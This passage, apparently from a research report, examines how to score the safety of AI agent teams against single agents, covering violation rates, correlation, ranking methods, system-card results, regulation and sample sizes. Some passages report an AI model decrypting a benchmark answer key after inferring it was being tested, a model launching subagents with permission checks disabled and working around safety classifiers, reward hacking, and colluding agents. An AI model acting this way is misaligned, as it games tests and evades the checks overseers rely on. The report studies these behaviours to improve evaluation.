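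The framework does not yet use the team version and lists its possible role as an automatic veto as awaiting validation, so the denominator can still be changed. A rate per action can help a developer estimate how reliable each step is, but it is a poor way to compare configurations that take different numbers of steps to do the same job.

Even a rate per task can fall this way if the evaluator counts every subtask as a task. Ten violations in 100 user requests is a rate of 10%, but if the orchestrator divides each request into four subtasks, the same ten violations in 400 subtasks is a rate of 2.5%. Counting user requests avoids this, because their number doesn't depend on how the orchestrator divides them.

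### Scoring a team by its worst agent

If the evaluator uses the highest violation rate among the agents as the team's score, harmless helpers can't dilute it. Some evidence suggests that a team's weakest member matters more than its average. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) found that when a strong orchestrator relied on a weaker subagent, the team's error rate was often close to the weaker model's, although in one comparison it was about half that.

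A developer can lower the worst agent's score by dividing a risky job among several agents. Suppose five subagents each pay a fifth of the invoices in every batch. Each skips approval in 2% of batches, and no two skip it in the same batch. The worst agent's rate is 2%, but 10% of batches contain an unapproved payment.

More generally, if pᵢ is the share of runs in which agent i breaks a rule, then

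max(pᵢ) ≤ P(at least one violation) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ).

The worst agent's rate is therefore only a lower limit on the team's rate, and only if the individual rates come from runs of the whole team. If the agents were tested separately, the team's rate can be below or above the limits, as with A and B, where neither agent can divert money alone.

To score individual agents, the evaluator also has to decide which agent was at fault. If the orchestrator doesn't pass on the €10,000 rule and a subagent then makes a large payment, the evaluator could blame the orchestrator, the subagent or both. This choice can change the mean over agents and the worst agent's score, but not the share of batches with a violation.

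*A Unified Evaluation Framework* would require evaluators to check that the log assigns each action and violation to the agent that produced it. Such a log shows which agent acted, but not whose mistake caused the action. Yang and colleagues found that 20 of the 44 evaluations used complete records of what the agents did, but only one of those 20 provided an explicit graph of how the events depended on each other. They add that even such a graph doesn't prove causation, and recommend testing the suspected cause by replaying the run under controlled conditions or removing a part. In the invoice example, the evaluator could restore the missing rule and see whether the subagent still paid.

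### Counting any violation

The any-violation rule counts the share of runs in which at least one thing went wrong. Renaming agents or adding idle ones can't change it. But a run with more decisions has more opportunities for a violation. If a run contains n decisions, and each breaks a rule with probability p independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of fifty independent decisions has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. The result is the same whether one agent makes all fifty decisions or fifty agents make one each, so a score of 39.5% for a team of fifty doesn't show that having many agents is dangerous. The tasks being compared must also involve the same number of decisions, because a single agent making only ten would score 9.6% without being any more careful.

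If the decisions are perfectly correlated, so that either all fifty break the rule or none do, the chance of at least one violation is only 1%. Real teams probably fall in between. Yang and colleagues note that shared models, prompts or sources of evidence can correlate agents' behaviour, much as communication can correlate evaluation runs.

Suppose that in a share r of runs all the decisions come out the same way, and in the other runs they are independent. The correlation between any two decisions is then r, and the chance of at least one violation is

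r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ).

With r = 0.5, this gives 20.2%. Other patterns with the same correlation would give different results, so an evaluator with only the error rate and the correlation can't calculate the team's score reliably. It is safer to run the whole team many times and count the runs with a violation.

The low score for correlated decisions can be misleading, because the average number of violations is the same as for independent decisions. Fifty decisions at 1% each produce an average of 0.5 violations per run. If every violation is an unapproved payment of €14,000 that the company can't recover, the average loss is €7,000 per run. Most bad runs contain one or two such payments when the decisions are independent, but when they are perfectly correlated, the company loses €700,000 in one run out of a hundred.

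Which pattern is worse depends on the harm. If the danger is a leaked password, one leak is enough to cause the harm, so 39.5% against 1% is the right comparison. If the company would go bankrupt after losing €500,000, the correlated team is far more dangerous, despite its better score. The any-violation rate therefore needs to be reported with a measure of how much harm occurred.

Correlated mistakes also weaken safeguards that depend on several agents. If two checking agents each miss 10% of bad payments, 1% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 10% do when they always miss the same ones. The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends designing safety controls with correlated failures in mind and testing across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure.

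### Final results and the stages before them

An evaluator can also score only the result and ignore what happened inside the system. This makes it easy to compare a single agent with a team, since the number of agents and messages doesn't enter the calculation. However, an attempt to cause harm counts as safe if it has no lasting effect.

*OpenAgentSafety* (2025) scores each run in two ways. A script checks the final state of the files, databases and websites for specific kinds of damage, and a language model reads the agent's actions and reasoning. The script can miss an unsafe attempt that failed, which the language model may catch. But the language model can also be wrong, and the paper treats frequent disagreement between the two methods as a possible sign that the language model misses some kinds of unsafe behavior.

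Whether a failed attempt should count depends on what the score is for. When the bank blocks an unapproved payment, the company loses nothing, so an estimate of its current losses can leave that payment out. A propensity score should include it, because the agent chose to pay. The attempt would also matter for estimating risk if the company moved to a bank that doesn't block such payments.

Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined, 40 recorded at least the messages or actions of individual agents, and the other four relied only on final outputs or the outcome of an episode.

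Hagag and colleagues scored by stage, which keeps more of this information. Their coding results for GPT-4o show how much the score depends on which stages an evaluator counts. In one configuration, a "batch executor" carries out a detailed plan from the orchestrator, and in the other, the orchestrator assigns the work to four specialists.

| Outcome on 160 harmful coding tasks | Batch executor | Four specialists |
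|---|---|---|
| Refused at any stage | 61.3% | 57.5% |
| Partial harm | 15.6% | 25.0% |
| Completed harm | 23.1% | 17.5% |
| Any harmful action (partial or completed) | 38.7% | 42.5% |

The four specialists look safer than the batch executor if the evaluator counts only completed harmful tasks, but less safe if the evaluator counts any harmful action. The specialists refused slightly less often but finished fewer of the harmful tasks they started. Lower ability may partly explain why they finished fewer, since they completed 48% of the harmless coding tasks and the batch executor completed 56%.

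A weighted score doesn't avoid the choice. The batch executor completed 37 harmful tasks and partly completed 25, while the specialists completed 28 and partly completed 40. If partial harm counts w times as much as completed harm, the totals are

37 + 25w for the batch executor and 28 + 40w for the specialists.

These are equal when w = 0.6. The specialists look safer with a lower weight, and the batch executor looks safer with a higher one. An unfinished piece of malware may be useless, which would justify a low weight. A program that deletes half of a company's records before it stops has already done serious damage, so its weight should be high. The evaluator should fix the weight before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose which system looks safer.

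This reversal doesn't establish which configuration is safer. The gap is nine tasks for completed harm and six for any harmful action. If we treat the two sets of results as independent samples, these gaps are about 1.3 and 0.7 standard errors, so either could easily be due to chance.

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal for teams in which some agents are instructed to collude on a harmful goal. With GPT-4, the attack fully succeeded in 4% of cases in a team with an orchestrator and in 2% of cases in a team whose agents hand work directly to each other. But if a case counts when at least one colluding agent succeeds, the rates are 18% and 30%. Each team had about 50 cases, so 4% and 2% are two cases and one case. The second comparison is more informative, though a 12-point gap could be chance in a sample this small.

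### Harm per completed task

A system can have few violations because it is careful or because it doesn't get much done. Dividing harm by the number of completed tasks is one way to adjust for this.

Suppose a single agent attempts 100 batches of invoices, finishes 90 and commits nine violations, while a team attempts 100, finishes 60 and commits seven. The team looks safer per attempt (0.07 violations against 0.09) but less safe per finished batch (0.117 against 0.100). If the company retries unfinished batches and each retry goes like a first attempt, finishing 900 batches would take the single agent 1,000 attempts and produce 90 violations. The team would need 1,500 attempts and produce 105 violations.

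Harm per completed task suits a company with a fixed amount of work. It suits a regulator concerned about total harm less well, because a system that does ten times the work of another with nine times the harm would get a better score. The measure also becomes unstable when few tasks succeed. In Hagag and colleagues' desktop tests, none of the GPT-4o teams completed any of the 50 harmless tasks, so calculating it would require dividing by zero.

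When the harm comes from malicious users, calculating harm per completed task also requires an assumption about what share of requests in actual use will be harmful. Hagag and colleagues measured harm on one set of requests and useful work on another, so an evaluator would have to guess that share to combine the two results.

Kavathekar and colleagues combine safety and usefulness differently. Their safety score S takes account of whether a team refused, tried and failed, or carried out the attack. Their usefulness score U is the percentage of harmless tasks the team completed when nobody was attacking it. The combined scores they report match the harmonic mean,

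2SU / (S + U),

which is low if either score is low. Here are their results for the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, in two configurations:

| Configuration | Safety | Usefulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 35.7 | 21.0 | 26.5 |
| Agents taking turns in a fixed order | 54.5 | 17.0 | 25.9 |

The team with an orchestrator gets a slightly higher combined score even though its safety score is almost 19 points lower. There were 100 harmless tasks, so the four extra tasks it completed outweighed the difference in safety. Someone who chose a configuration by the combined score alone would pick the less safe one without knowing it. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting usefulness separately from security, which would make this trade-off visible.

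### How copies distort a ranking

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) developed the idea that redundant agents shouldn't change a score. The paper predates today's agent teams and deals with rankings of AI systems that compete with each other, such as programs that play Go.

Many such rankings use the Elo system, which comes from chess. If players i and j have ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, the predicted probability that i wins is

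1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

After each game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, and both change more if the result was unexpected. A player's rating therefore depends on its opponents, and adding copies of an opponent the player usually beats can raise the rating.

Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of three agents that behave like rock, paper and scissors. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each about 99% of the time. If they all play each other equally often, their ratings are equal, which is reasonable because none is better overall.

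Suppose someone enters a second copy of C, and A and B play as they did before. B now beats two of its three opponents, while A loses to two of its three. If all four play each other equally often, the Elo ratings settle with B about 90 points above the two copies of C and A about 90 points below them. These ratings predict that B will beat A about 74% of the time, although A wins 99% of their games.

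Balduzzi and colleagues propose that an evaluation method should be invariant, meaning that its results stay the same when someone adds redundant copies of an agent or a task. Elo ratings and ordinary averages over tasks fail this requirement. If a model fails one of ten tests, its failure rate is 10%, but adding ten copies of a test that it passes lowers the rate to 5%.

Nash averaging weights each agent by solving a game. Two imaginary players each choose a mixture of agents, aiming to do well against the other's mixture. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its mixture. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. Each agent's score is its average performance against that mixture.

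The original three agents each get a weight of 1/3. When someone adds a copy of C, A and B keep their weights, and C and its copy get 1/6 each. All the agents still have equal scores, so the copy has no effect.

Nash averaging has drawbacks that matter for safety. The weights depend on which agents and tasks are in the data, and a small change in the results can change the weights sharply. Balduzzi and colleagues also acknowledge that the evaluator loses control over what counts most. A test of unapproved payments might get little or no weight, even if the company considers it the most important test.

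They left open whether other invariant methods could avoid these problems. New proposals still use Elo ratings. *A Unified Evaluation Framework* includes them among its ways of ranking models from a judge's comparisons, and places systems in bands by which quarter of the pool they rank in. If someone added 12 copies of the weakest system to a pool of eight, the system ranked fifth would move from the third quarter to the top quarter, because it would now be fifth of 20. The framework requires an independent review before a submission enters its reference pool. This might catch obvious copies, but near-copies under different names would be harder to detect.

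Nash averaging also doesn't directly solve the problem of harmless helpers in a team. Balduzzi and colleagues rank agents that compete, but the invoice team's agents work together, and the agent that formats dates isn't a copy of the one that makes payments. The evaluator can apply the same principle more simply by treating the whole team as one system and counting violations per user request.

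## Which configurations developers, outside evaluators and regulators test

Safety results usually appear under a model's name, even when the evaluator tested an agent. Risk thresholds also refer to models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) aims to identify capability levels at which a frontier model without additional safeguards could pose severe risk. On that wording, test results from a team of agents built on Gemini count as evidence about Gemini, and the team has no threshold of its own.

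Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), guidance on designing, running and reporting such tests, has the same focus. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be, and summarizes this as one question: "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?"

Whether a team of subagents did the right thing depends on which input the evaluator judges it against. A subagent that pays €14,000 without having seen the €10,000 rule has arguably done the right thing given its own input, but the team hasn't, because the team's input included the rule. For a result to hold in deployment, an evaluator has to start from the input that the company gives the whole team, since users don't write the subagent's instructions.

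Some results published under a model's name also depend on the people and software involved in the test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a test from the system card for Anthropic's newest models in which biologists had 16 hours to complete a task on bacteriophages with Claude Mythos 5.2. Thirteen of the 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Teams also ran into operational problems, which Anthropic attributes partly to "specific product surfaces and tool use", so better software might have raised the result.

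In its threat modelling for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind looked for scenarios in which the model could give attackers meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attacker in such a scenario could use a team of agents, so evaluators have a reason to test teams even though the threshold is defined for the model.

### One benchmark with a single agent and a team

Anthropic has reported capability scores for teams of agents for at least a year. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, gives BrowseComp results for both a single agent and a team. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online.

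| Result for Claude Opus 4.6 | Single agent | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 83.73% | 86.57% |
| Problems with an unintended solution | 3 | 11 |

The percentages correspond to 1,060 and 1,096 correct answers. If we treat the results as independent samples, the team's lead of 36 questions is about two standard errors, so it is probably real. It doesn't show whether a team searches better or just searches more. Telling those apart would take an equal-budget comparison like Tran and Kiela's. An average budget would also describe these runs poorly. One run used about 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026), so the median was about 1.1 million.

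The second row of the table is closer to a safety result. An unintended solution here means the agents took the answer from benchmark materials that had ended up online. Most cases involved ordinary leaks, such as papers and blog posts. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* describes two runs in which the model inferred that it was being tested, identified the benchmark, found its code and decrypted the answer key.

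The team's rate was 3.7 times the single agent's (0.87% against 0.24%). But if both configurations were equally prone to this, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. The team may also have had more opportunities to cheat. If it ran 3.7 times as many searches, the model was no more likely to cheat per search in a team than alone, although users would still get more of these answers from the team.

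Mistakes in reporting budgets can mislead readers who compare configurations. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected one description from a limit of 1 million tokens to an unlimited budget. A reader who had compared that score with a team's score at 1 million tokens would have unknowingly made an unfair comparison. More effort isn't always better. According to a correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "high" effort rather than "max".

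Some capability benchmarks can no longer show an advantage for teams. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, so a team built on the same model could only tie or do worse.

### Subagents in safety results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, with the same weights but different safeguards. "Configuration" here does not refer to the number of agents. Each section states which configuration Anthropic tested. Results for Mythos 5.1 show what the model can do, while results for Fable 5.1 show what the general public gets.

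The card's tests of multi-agent work are in the capabilities chapter. The agentic safety chapter is arranged by product and activity, with sections on malicious use of Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), malicious computer use, influence campaigns, and resistance to instructions hidden in material an agent reads. These headings don't show how many agents took part, because a coding agent may be able to start subagents itself.

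Newer models may also delegate to subagents without being asked. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article on Claude Opus 5, reports Anthropic's claim that the model is better at doing this. Unless the scaffold prevents delegation, an evaluator who gives such a model a coding tool can't be sure in advance how many agents will do the work, and has to log the number for each run.

The Mythos 5.1 card reports that Anthropic, while monitoring its own staff's use of the model, found cases in which Mythos 5.1 launched subagents with permission checks disabled. Together with cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, these made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

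A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task can take a thousand of them. If each had an independent 0.01% chance of such a workaround, the chance of at least one in the task would be

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The true share of tasks is probably much lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and the cases may cluster in a few tasks. But a company can't use a rate per completion to work out how often a long job includes a workaround.

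The advantage of monitoring over tests is that it covers the configurations people actually use, including any teams of agents they set up. But it can't establish what the same model would have done in another arrangement, because staff don't assign tasks to single agents and teams at random.

Anthropic's system cards show that changing the scaffold can change a safety score. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, the safety instructions in that product's prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests, in both single messages and longer conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests in Claude Code and in computer use without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production. In these tests, Opus 5.5 refused the smallest share of malicious requests among the models compared.

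Leaving those safeguards out should make the result a cautious estimate for Anthropic's own products, but not necessarily for a team of subagents. Dividing a request among subagents can reduce safety, and only testing the team would show whether this outweighs the protection the safeguards add.

Anthropic's main alignment test is an automated audit. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the audit covers thousands of simulated scenarios, and Anthropic broadened its alignment testing for this model to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Impossible tasks are a sensible addition because they played a role in the Hugging Face incident, but a test with a single agent can reproduce only part of what happened, since that agent has no peers to recruit. Anthropic may also have tested groups of agents for the Mythos 5.2 card, as Mowshowitz's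 heading for one of its alignment sections, "The Anti-Swarm", suggests.

The audit's unit of analysis is the transcript. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic examined the models' internal states and reported that treating the situation as a test appeared to influence a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the models' behaviour, or in which direction.

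A subagent told only to press "Send" has fewer clues that it is in a test than an agent that reads the whole scenario. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a single agent could score higher on safety than a team of subagents but be no safer in real use.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caveat to its alignment results, saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Under this caveat, a clean result for one configuration is not evidence that the system behaves the same way in others.

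OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests in agentic settings more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in severe cases where the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. An agent has to see that context to recognize the danger, and a subagent may never receive it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other claims, that its models are unlikely to cause much harm through unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Its limitations include the possibility that such misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. An example would be a model that behaves well alone but drops constraints when given a narrow assignment, so tests of subagent teams bear directly on this claim.

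### What outside evaluators count

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, has one report per model. Its Reward Hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model (November 2026) | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
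| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |

A run is a good unit for comparing a single agent with a team, because adding harmless helpers doesn't add runs. Averaging over scenarios hides more. A score of 8.0% could mean that a model cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. In the second case, a company whose work resembled one of those two scenarios would have a much bigger problem than the score suggests.

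Gray Swan measures misuse in a different unit, the chance that an attack gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt. The choice of unit greatly affects the result. In Gray Swan's public competition in November, 2.8% of attempts succeeded (157,308 of 5.7 million, each a user message), but 26% of participants succeeded at least once (1,179 of 4,508).

Both figures describe the same record. The average participant sent about 1,260 messages, and someone who sent that many, with an independent 2.8% chance of success on each, would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. So either a minority of skilled participants had most of the successes, or many people sent only a few messages. For a developer worried about persistent attackers, 26% is more informative.

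METR also tests models before release, but on a narrower question. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, using Anthropic's API for 10 business days. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR states that its summary doesn't assess the model's alignment. An evaluator with this kind of access can build its own scaffold, but has little time to try many.

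Longer access inside a company could help outside evaluators find out which configurations its staff use, and then test those. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's.

AISI tested a configuration that ordinary customers don't have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI's July runs used Claude Mythos 5 without the hacking safeguards that come with models like Fable 5. This is a reasonable way to measure what the model can do, but the rate of unsanctioned actions in those runs isn't an estimate of the rate for customers who use Fable 5 with its safeguards on.

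AISI no longer gives agents internet access as standard in these tests. This protects outsiders but also changes the score, because an agent without internet access can't harm real organisations online, even if it would with access. A lower rate in new tests therefore wouldn't by itself show that models have become safer.

### Models and systems in EU law

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between models and systems. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. It becomes part of an AI system when someone adds components such as a user interface. The model behind the invoice team is therefore a general-purpose model. The Act's definition of a system doesn't depend on the number of agents, so the single agent and the team of an orchestrator and four subagents would each be one system.

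EU law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce any systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which calls for testing a model with scaffolding and tools equivalent to those in its expected use, and for getting at least as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could. A developer whose product launches subagents would therefore have good reason to test the model with subagents, even though the legal duty concerns the model.

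Anthropic covers the Code in its Frontier Compliance Framework. Under that framework, outside evaluators test versions of a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. The Code's wording about expected use also gives evaluators a reason to vary the system around the model.

Comparing a new model with an older one that a developer has already judged safe may not show that the new model is safe in a team of agents. METR (2025) published example text for a developer's safety framework that includes a section on "similarly safe or safer models". Models that look similar when tested alone can still differ in teams. On Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, the gap between teams and single agents was far larger with Opus 4.6 than with Sonnet 4.6.

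The legal distinction leaves a gap when a company buys access to a model and assembles its own team of agents. The model's developer may never see that team, and the company's duties depend on what it uses the team for. The Act treats judging people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and its accuracy and robustness rules for such uses apply to the whole system. A chain of four agents like the one Bajaj and colleagues tested would have to meet those rules as a whole, with the agents in the order the company runs them. Paying suppliers' invoices isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so those rules wouldn't require anyone to test the invoice team.

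### Where a system ends

Even an evaluator who wants to test the whole system has to decide what belongs to it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, counts a component as an agent only if it has its own loop of planning, acting and observing. A critic that the software calls once to comment on a draft would not count as a separate agent, as under Kim and colleagues' definition.

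The Gradient Institute considers the boundary between organisations more important. It sorts deployments into three tiers by how much governance the interacting agents share.

In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent. The invoice team belongs here, and the company can test the whole team, change any prompt and run everything again.

Suppose the company then lets its team of agents settle disputed invoices with a supplier's agent on a shared trading platform. This is the second tier, in which several organisations follow agreed rules but none controls the whole system. The company may not be able to read the other agent's instructions or run it a thousand times. The supplier might also replace its model the day after the test, which would make any score for the two sets of agents together out of date.

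In the third tier, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. The company can't list the agents its team will deal with, so it has no fixed system to test. The Gradient Institute warns that failures can come from interactions that no single organisation's controls cover, and it lists multi-agent evaluation among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

Agents may also perform worse once they cross this boundary. Anthropic observes that they work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but stumble when they deal with long-lived peers that have their own goals. The company's subagents are close to the first case and the supplier's agent to the second. A good score for the invoice team on its own is therefore weak evidence about how it will handle a dispute. The company could test the team against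 simulated suppliers, including dishonest ones, but the usefulness of the result would depend on how closely they resembled the agents the team later met.

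## Which properties evaluators should require of a score

An evaluator who compares a single agent with a team of subagents needs a score that depends on what the two systems do, not on how someone labelled the log or prepared the test. There are six properties the evaluator could ask for:

1. Renaming, merging or splitting the agents in a fixed record of actions leaves the score unchanged.
2. Adding idle or duplicate agents that change no outcome doesn't improve the score.
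3. Splitting a test item preserves the information it depends on, and the same scoring method applies to both systems.
4. A comparison of two scores uses equal inference budgets or reports both.
5. A capability bound never falls when the evaluator allows more configurations.
6. Anyone who claims that two configurations are equally safe tests the claim within a stated margin, for each model and benchmark separately.

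### Renaming agents and adding idle ones

Let h be the scoring rule and R the record of a run. A relabelling π may rename agents, merge several into one or split one into several, but it leaves every action and outcome as it was. The score has the renaming property if

h(π(R)) = h(R)

for every relabelling. Suppose the subagent that makes payments skips approval in 10 of 100 batches, and the software restarts it under a new name halfway through. If five violations fall in each half, the worst agent's count drops from 10 per 100 batches to 5, although every payment is the same. To check for this fault, an evaluator can merge and split the labels in saved logs at random and score them again. Sampling error can't explain a difference, because the log is fixed, so any change in the score is a failure.

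A scoring rule such as the share of unsafe actions can pass that check and still reward padding. If R⁺ is the record with an idle agent's entries added, and h is a violation rate, the requirement is

h(R⁺) ≥ h(R).

The evaluator can test this by adding harmless entries to a saved log and scoring it again. The requirement covers only agents that change no outcome. A second checker that catches bad payments makes the system safer, so the score should improve.

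Copies cause a related problem in rankings of many systems. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, call a rating clone-invariant if a copy gets the same rating as the original and existing ratings don't change. Balduzzi and colleagues had already shown that ordinary averages and Elo ratings fail this test. One example in *Deviation Ratings* is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users submit prompts and compare models' answers. Anyone could inflate a model's score there by submitting many similar prompts that the model handles well.

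*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tests for this by adding eight copies to a set of eight agents, running each ranking method on all 16, and checking how well the method ranks the original eight.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects to applying the same principle to tasks, because if copies of a task never count, the evaluator has no way to give important tasks more weight. But an evaluator can state the weights openly and, for instance, base them on how often each kind of task comes up in the company's work. Repeating a task has the same effect on the average but hides the weights.

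### Keeping each test item whole

Splitting a test item among agents damages it if they lose something they need to give the answer marked correct. Gringras found an extreme case while trying three commercial agent frameworks on BBQ, the social-bias benchmark. The software had left the answer options out of the prompt, so four models could not choose "unknown", which looked like severe bias.

An evaluator can look for such losses by logging every call and searching each one for the material the test item depends on, as Gringras did for map-reduce. If an instruction appears in a worker's call, the worker received it but may not have followed it.

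The evaluator can then restore the missing material and run the same items again. In the October version of Gringras's study, this recovered 91% of Opus 4.6's loss but none of Llama 4's. The new prompts also included an instruction for the workers to consider the options, which may account for some of the recovery.

The scoring method has to stay the same too. When Gringras used keywords to identify subagent calls that leaked information, 39.3% were flagged. When a language model judged the same 407 calls, it flagged 4.4%. An evaluator who used keywords for the team and a language model for the single agent could report a large safety gap where none exists.

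The requirement doesn't cover losses that would also happen in deployment, such as a dropped €10,000 rule, which belong in the team's score.

### Why equal behaviour is a hypothesis

A safety score should keep test items whole and ignore names and idle agents. A score that fails any of these requirements is faulty, regardless of which system is safer.

Equal scores for a single agent and a team would be a bad requirement. A scoring rule could meet it by giving every system 100% or by copying the single agent's score to the team. Both rules would be useless because they ignore what the team does.

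Nobody can use a model without some configuration, even if it's only a single prompt and answer. A safety score for "the model" is therefore a score for one configuration or a summary of several, and it doesn't necessarily apply to both systems just because they use the same model. A summary can be useful if the developer lists the configurations it covers. But it's a hypothesis that the model behaves equally safely in all of them, and experiments with teams have often contradicted it.

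### Budgets and capability bounds

The number of attempts is part of a system's budget. *CT0* (2026), which introduces a cybersecurity model, notes that OpenAI's system cards for its GPT-5 series report hacking scores as the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. It accepts such scores as upper bounds for decisions about risk but argues that they can't share an axis with single-attempt scores. If each attempt at a task has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 12 succeeds is

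1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 93%.

A team that gets one attempt and succeeds 60% of the time would look weaker than this agent, even though the team is three times as likely to succeed per attempt.

Evaluators can often match budgets after the runs are finished. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) recorded how many tokens each run used, then counted a success only if the run had stayed within a chosen limit. For one model, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly changed the success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison because the model, the benchmark and the run stay the same. In its Cybench results, most models stopped improving after about 50 calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new tasks after 800 calls.

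This method can't show what would happen with a larger budget, and an agent that knew its budget was small might have worked differently. A team's total should count the tokens that the orchestrator and every subagent used, not the tokens they were allowed. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini 2.5's visible reasoning levelled off well below the limit they had set.

Equal budgets can still be too small for both systems. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A fixed limit tends to cut off the longest tasks first, so it hides the most worrying abilities. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, recommends reporting capability as a function of the budget and comparing models at matched budgets.

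A capability bound estimates the most that a model can do in any configuration the evaluator allows. If F is the set of allowed configurations and s(c) is the true success rate of configuration c, the bound is

B(F) = max s(c) over all c in F.

Adding configurations to F can't lower this maximum, because someone who gains an option can ignore it. Tran and Kiela's proof about messages uses the same idea.

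An evaluator breaks this rule by averaging over configurations or by reporting only the newest one. If a single agent completes 45 of 100 hacking tasks and a team completes 35, the average is 40, so testing the team makes the model look less dangerous. To check for this, the evaluator can remove configurations one at a time and recalculate the bound, which should never rise.

The rule applies to true success rates, because the highest of several measured rates is partly luck. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work in *Beyond Success Rate*, the runs that cost the most didn't always score highest, so the bound should be the best result at any budget up to the limit. That bound is still provisional. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two simulated attacks and reports that performance rose steadily with the logarithm of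 the compute, with no plateau.

### How many items an equivalence claim needs

A claim of equal safety can fail for one model or one kind of request even when the averages look good. Gringras found that map-reduce raised the overall score on XSTest and OR-Bench, which mix harmless requests with unsafe ones. Part of the gain came from fewer needless refusals, and GPT-5.2's rate fell from 57.1% to 37.1%. But Llama 4 also refused fewer of the unsafe requests (83.2%, down from 94.4%), which an evaluator would miss by looking only at the overall score.

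Separate tests need many more items. Zarathu, which publishes online sample-size calculators, gives a formula for comparing one group with a fixed value. Comparing two groups doubles the variance. If both configurations are truly safe in a share p of cases and the margin is δ, the number of items needed per configuration is

n = 2p(1 − p)(z₁ + z₂)² / δ².

Here z₁ is 1.645, for a 5% chance of wrongly declaring equivalence when the true difference is at the margin. And z₂ is 1.282, for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when there is no true difference. With p = 0.9 and a margin of two percentage points,

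n = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 2.926² / 0.02² ≈ 3,854.

Medical trials can often use far smaller samples because their margins are wider. In an example from UC Davis Health, a new drug counts as equivalent if its response rate is within 10 percentage points of the standard drug's 85%. The same formula gives a sample size of about 219 patients per group.

Samples as small as those of Hagag and colleagues can't support a two-point claim. With 100 independent tasks per configuration, even if both configurations scored 90%, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between them would be about plus or minus seven points.

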